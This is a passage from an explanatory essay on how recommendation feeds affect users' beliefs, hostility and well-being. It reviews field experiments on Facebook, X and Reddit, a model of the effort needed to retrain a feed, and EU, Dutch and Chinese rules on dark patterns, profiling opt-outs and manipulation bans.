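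People can also be wrong about what is good for them. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a laboratory experiment in which about 1,000 people read feeds of short arguments on political and social topics. They often found the posts with the most engagement interesting, insightful and of high quality, but these posts tended to leave them with less accurate beliefs. A feed ranked by readers' ratings could therefore also make their beliefs less accurate.

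### A six-month trial on three platforms

A platform could instead promote content that experts consider constructive, whether or not users ask for it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the new rankings or to the platforms' usual ones, and a browser extension changed their feeds for up to six months.

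Two of the rankings reordered posts and comments to favor qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, either with posts likely to interest both parties or with posts that challenged political stereotypes. The last added news from reliable sources with varied political views.

Together, the new rankings reduced partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. In recent decades, the gap has grown by about that much every two and a half years. About half of the reduction seems to have come from people feeling cooler toward their own party, although neither that change nor the change in feelings toward the other party was statistically significant on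 its own.

Well-being did not change measurably, and the trial was large enough to show that an average improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations was unlikely. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, most clearly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because unfamiliar posts replaced ones people valued.

The averages hide some differences between groups. These are the effects in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's results by party:

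| | Everyone | Democrats | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan hostility | −0.027 | −0.026 | −0.032 |
| Quality of experience | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.015 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.015 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.024 | +0.047 | −0.147 |

Hostility fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the results by race and sex were also similar, so average hostility fell without much change in the differences between groups. Checking results by group matters more for news knowledge, where the average effect was close to zero but people who weren't Democrats became worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Whether this widened a gap depends on which group knew more at the start. Stray and colleagues tested many outcomes in several groups, so a few differences could be due to chance, but this one was large compared with its margin of error.

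The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform that changed everyone's feed might therefore have a larger effect, particularly if creators started making more constructive posts. The trial shows that a platform can reduce hostility a little without users spending much less time on it. But it did not measure whether people made choices they would endorse on reflection, so it is only indirect evidence about the exploitation of biases.

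### How much effort does it take to retrain a feed?

Users can also try to teach a recommender what they want by ignoring tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. Its user has the same deliberate and automatic selves as in the model of moreishness described earlier.

Suppose someone at work wants calm music, which is worth 10 to them per recommendation. The service keeps suggesting a favorite singer, who is worth only 8 because the songs are distracting, but who keeps them listening for longer. If they refuse the singer once, they lose 8. In the model, the service then understands what they want, and they gain 2 on each later recommendation. It takes four of these to make up for the loss, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five recommendations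 ahead, counting the first:

*planning horizon needed = value of better item ÷ (value of better item − value of tempting item)*

The person would have to look ten recommendations ahead if the singer were worth 9, but only two if the singer were worth 5. Retraining the feed therefore takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though the person then loses less by giving in.

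A button that signals "I don't want this" can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. It lets the person tell the service what they want without refusing every tempting item:

*horizon needed with a button = (better value − tempting value × s + cost of pressing) ÷ (better value − tempting value)*

Here, *s* is how long the better item holds the person's attention compared with the tempting one. If calm music holds them half as long as the singer and pressing the button costs them 1, the horizon falls from 5 to (10 − 4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5. If pressing it cost 4, the button would not help.

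The burden also depends on other users. If enough people want calm music at work and are willing to refuse the singer, the service will suggest calm music from the start, and nobody has to plan ahead. People whose considered preferences are less common, who often already get worse recommendations, still have to plan ahead themselves.

Shirali's model has not been tested on real users, and it probably understates the effort they need to protect themselves. It assumes that the service knows how each type of user behaves, so a single refusal can reveal what someone wants. A real service learns less from one refusal, because people skip songs for many reasons. Someone who is tired or new to the service may also plan less far ahead, and would then get the feed that suits the platform.

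### Does switching the algorithm off undo its effects?

Opting out of an algorithmic feed takes less effort than retraining it. X's default feed is algorithmic, but it also offers a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment in which American users were paid to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the main sample, 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

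| | Chronological users who kept it | Chronological users who switched the algorithm on | Algorithm users who kept it | Algorithm users who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

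Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching it off had almost no effect on that measure, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an equally large shift in the opposite direction. Neither change affected well-being or hostility between the parties.

The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. Those activists' posts then appeared in these users' chronological feeds too. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

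An opt-out may therefore come too late to undo a feed's effects. Someone who switches to a chronological feed after five years still follows the accounts that the algorithm helped them find. Offering the choice when people sign up would avoid some of this. A platform could also list the accounts a person followed at the algorithm's suggestion and offer to unfollow them, although the experiment did not test this.

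The two halves of the table describe different people, and nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. This is an important weakness of the comparison, because people who had already chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The contrast remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. A change of opinion also doesn't prove exploitation, since people may change their minds for good reasons.

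In the same experiment, 63% of the people who had opted out of the default feed by choosing the chronological one had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the default. This implies that about 26% of graduates had opted out, compared with 21% of other users. The people who opted out were also slightly older, more often White and more frequent users of X. The education gap is modest and could reflect different tastes rather than skill, but it is consistent with an opt-out helping educated and experienced users most.

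### What EU law requires of recommenders

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act address these problems most directly. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are often called dark patterns. According to the text in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), the article does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. A shop's false "Only 2 left" label is therefore mainly a matter for consumer law.

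Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. If they offer several ways of ordering content, users must be able to find and change the setting easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated analysis of a person's data.

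None of these articles requires platforms to make the version without profiling the default, or sets a minimum standard for its quality. A platform could comply with Article 38 by offering a list of its most popular posts, which would suit people with mainstream tastes much better than everyone else.

### The Dutch order to remember users' choices

Meta offered feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram but hid the option behind a logo, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group that sued the company. Reopening either app also returned people to the profiled feed.

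On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke the Digital Services Act. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, explains that the court considered the constant resetting a dark pattern because having to choose repeatedly wears people down. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users and easier to find in several parts of the apps. The penalty for failing to comply was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

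Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. This was too late for the Dutch election that had made the case urgent, and about 4% of users were not due to get the changes until mid-March.

On March 10, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. By then, Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but planned to contest that finding in separate proceedings. In May, Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). That court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but will not reassess the facts.

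The order makes opting out much less work, since people have to choose only once. But Bits of Freedom had also complained that users who opted out lost direct access to features such as private messages. The appeal court did not rule on this complaint because the group had not attached a legal claim to it, so a platform may still be able to make its alternative feed less convenient.

It is also unclear how many people will use the setting, which Fabbri calls an important open question. Fabbri notes that the European Commission has sought outside experts to model how often people use such controls. Without figures by age or education, nobody can tell whether the order helped the users who most needed it.

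### Bans on manipulation

A ban can protect users even if they never change their settings. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This second ban addresses the concern that some groups are easier to exploit than others.

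Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A feed that drives a vulnerable teenager to self-harm could clearly qualify. A hotel site that misleads a million guests at a cost of $30 each might not, although the law also covers harm to groups. It is also hard for outsiders to prove that a system trained on clicks has learned to exploit a particular weakness.

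China combines bans with user control. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations or choose ones that don't target their personal characteristics. They also forbid algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and include protections for children and older people. The duty to offer an opt-out isn't limited to the largest platforms, as it is under Article 38 in the EU. However, the existence of these rules is not evidence that people use the opt-out or benefit from it.

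### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would add nearly twenty new duties and replace an older consumer protection directive with rules that apply directly in every EU country, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The EU proposal would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product is almost sold out. Companies could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for cross-border abuses (*EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, The Brussels Times, 2026). *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would also require an off switch for addictive features.

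Bans and off switches can have different effects on inequality. In an earlier example, a misleading default cost graduates an average of $2 each and people who had left school early $6. Suppose an off switch protects 40% of graduates but only 20% of early school leavers, because fewer of them find it:

| | Average loss, graduates | Average loss, early school leavers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
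| No protection | $2.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 | 3 to 1 |
| Off switch | $1.20 | $4.80 | $3.60 | 4 to 1 |
| Ban that works | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |

The switch helps both groups and slightly narrows the dollar gap between them, but early school leavers go from losing three times as much as graduates to losing four times as much. A ban removes the loss for everyone if regulators enforce it.

Bans work best against tricks that a law can describe, such as a false stock count. It is much harder to write a rule against a feed that has learned to favor what people click in haste, because the same ranking method can also find things they value. User controls may be more practical there, but they would protect more people if the safer setting were the default.

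In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU, but an average can't show whether the people who lose most today would gain most.

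The details may also change. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds significant advances in the proposal but says parts need clarifying or substantial improvement. As of mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it.
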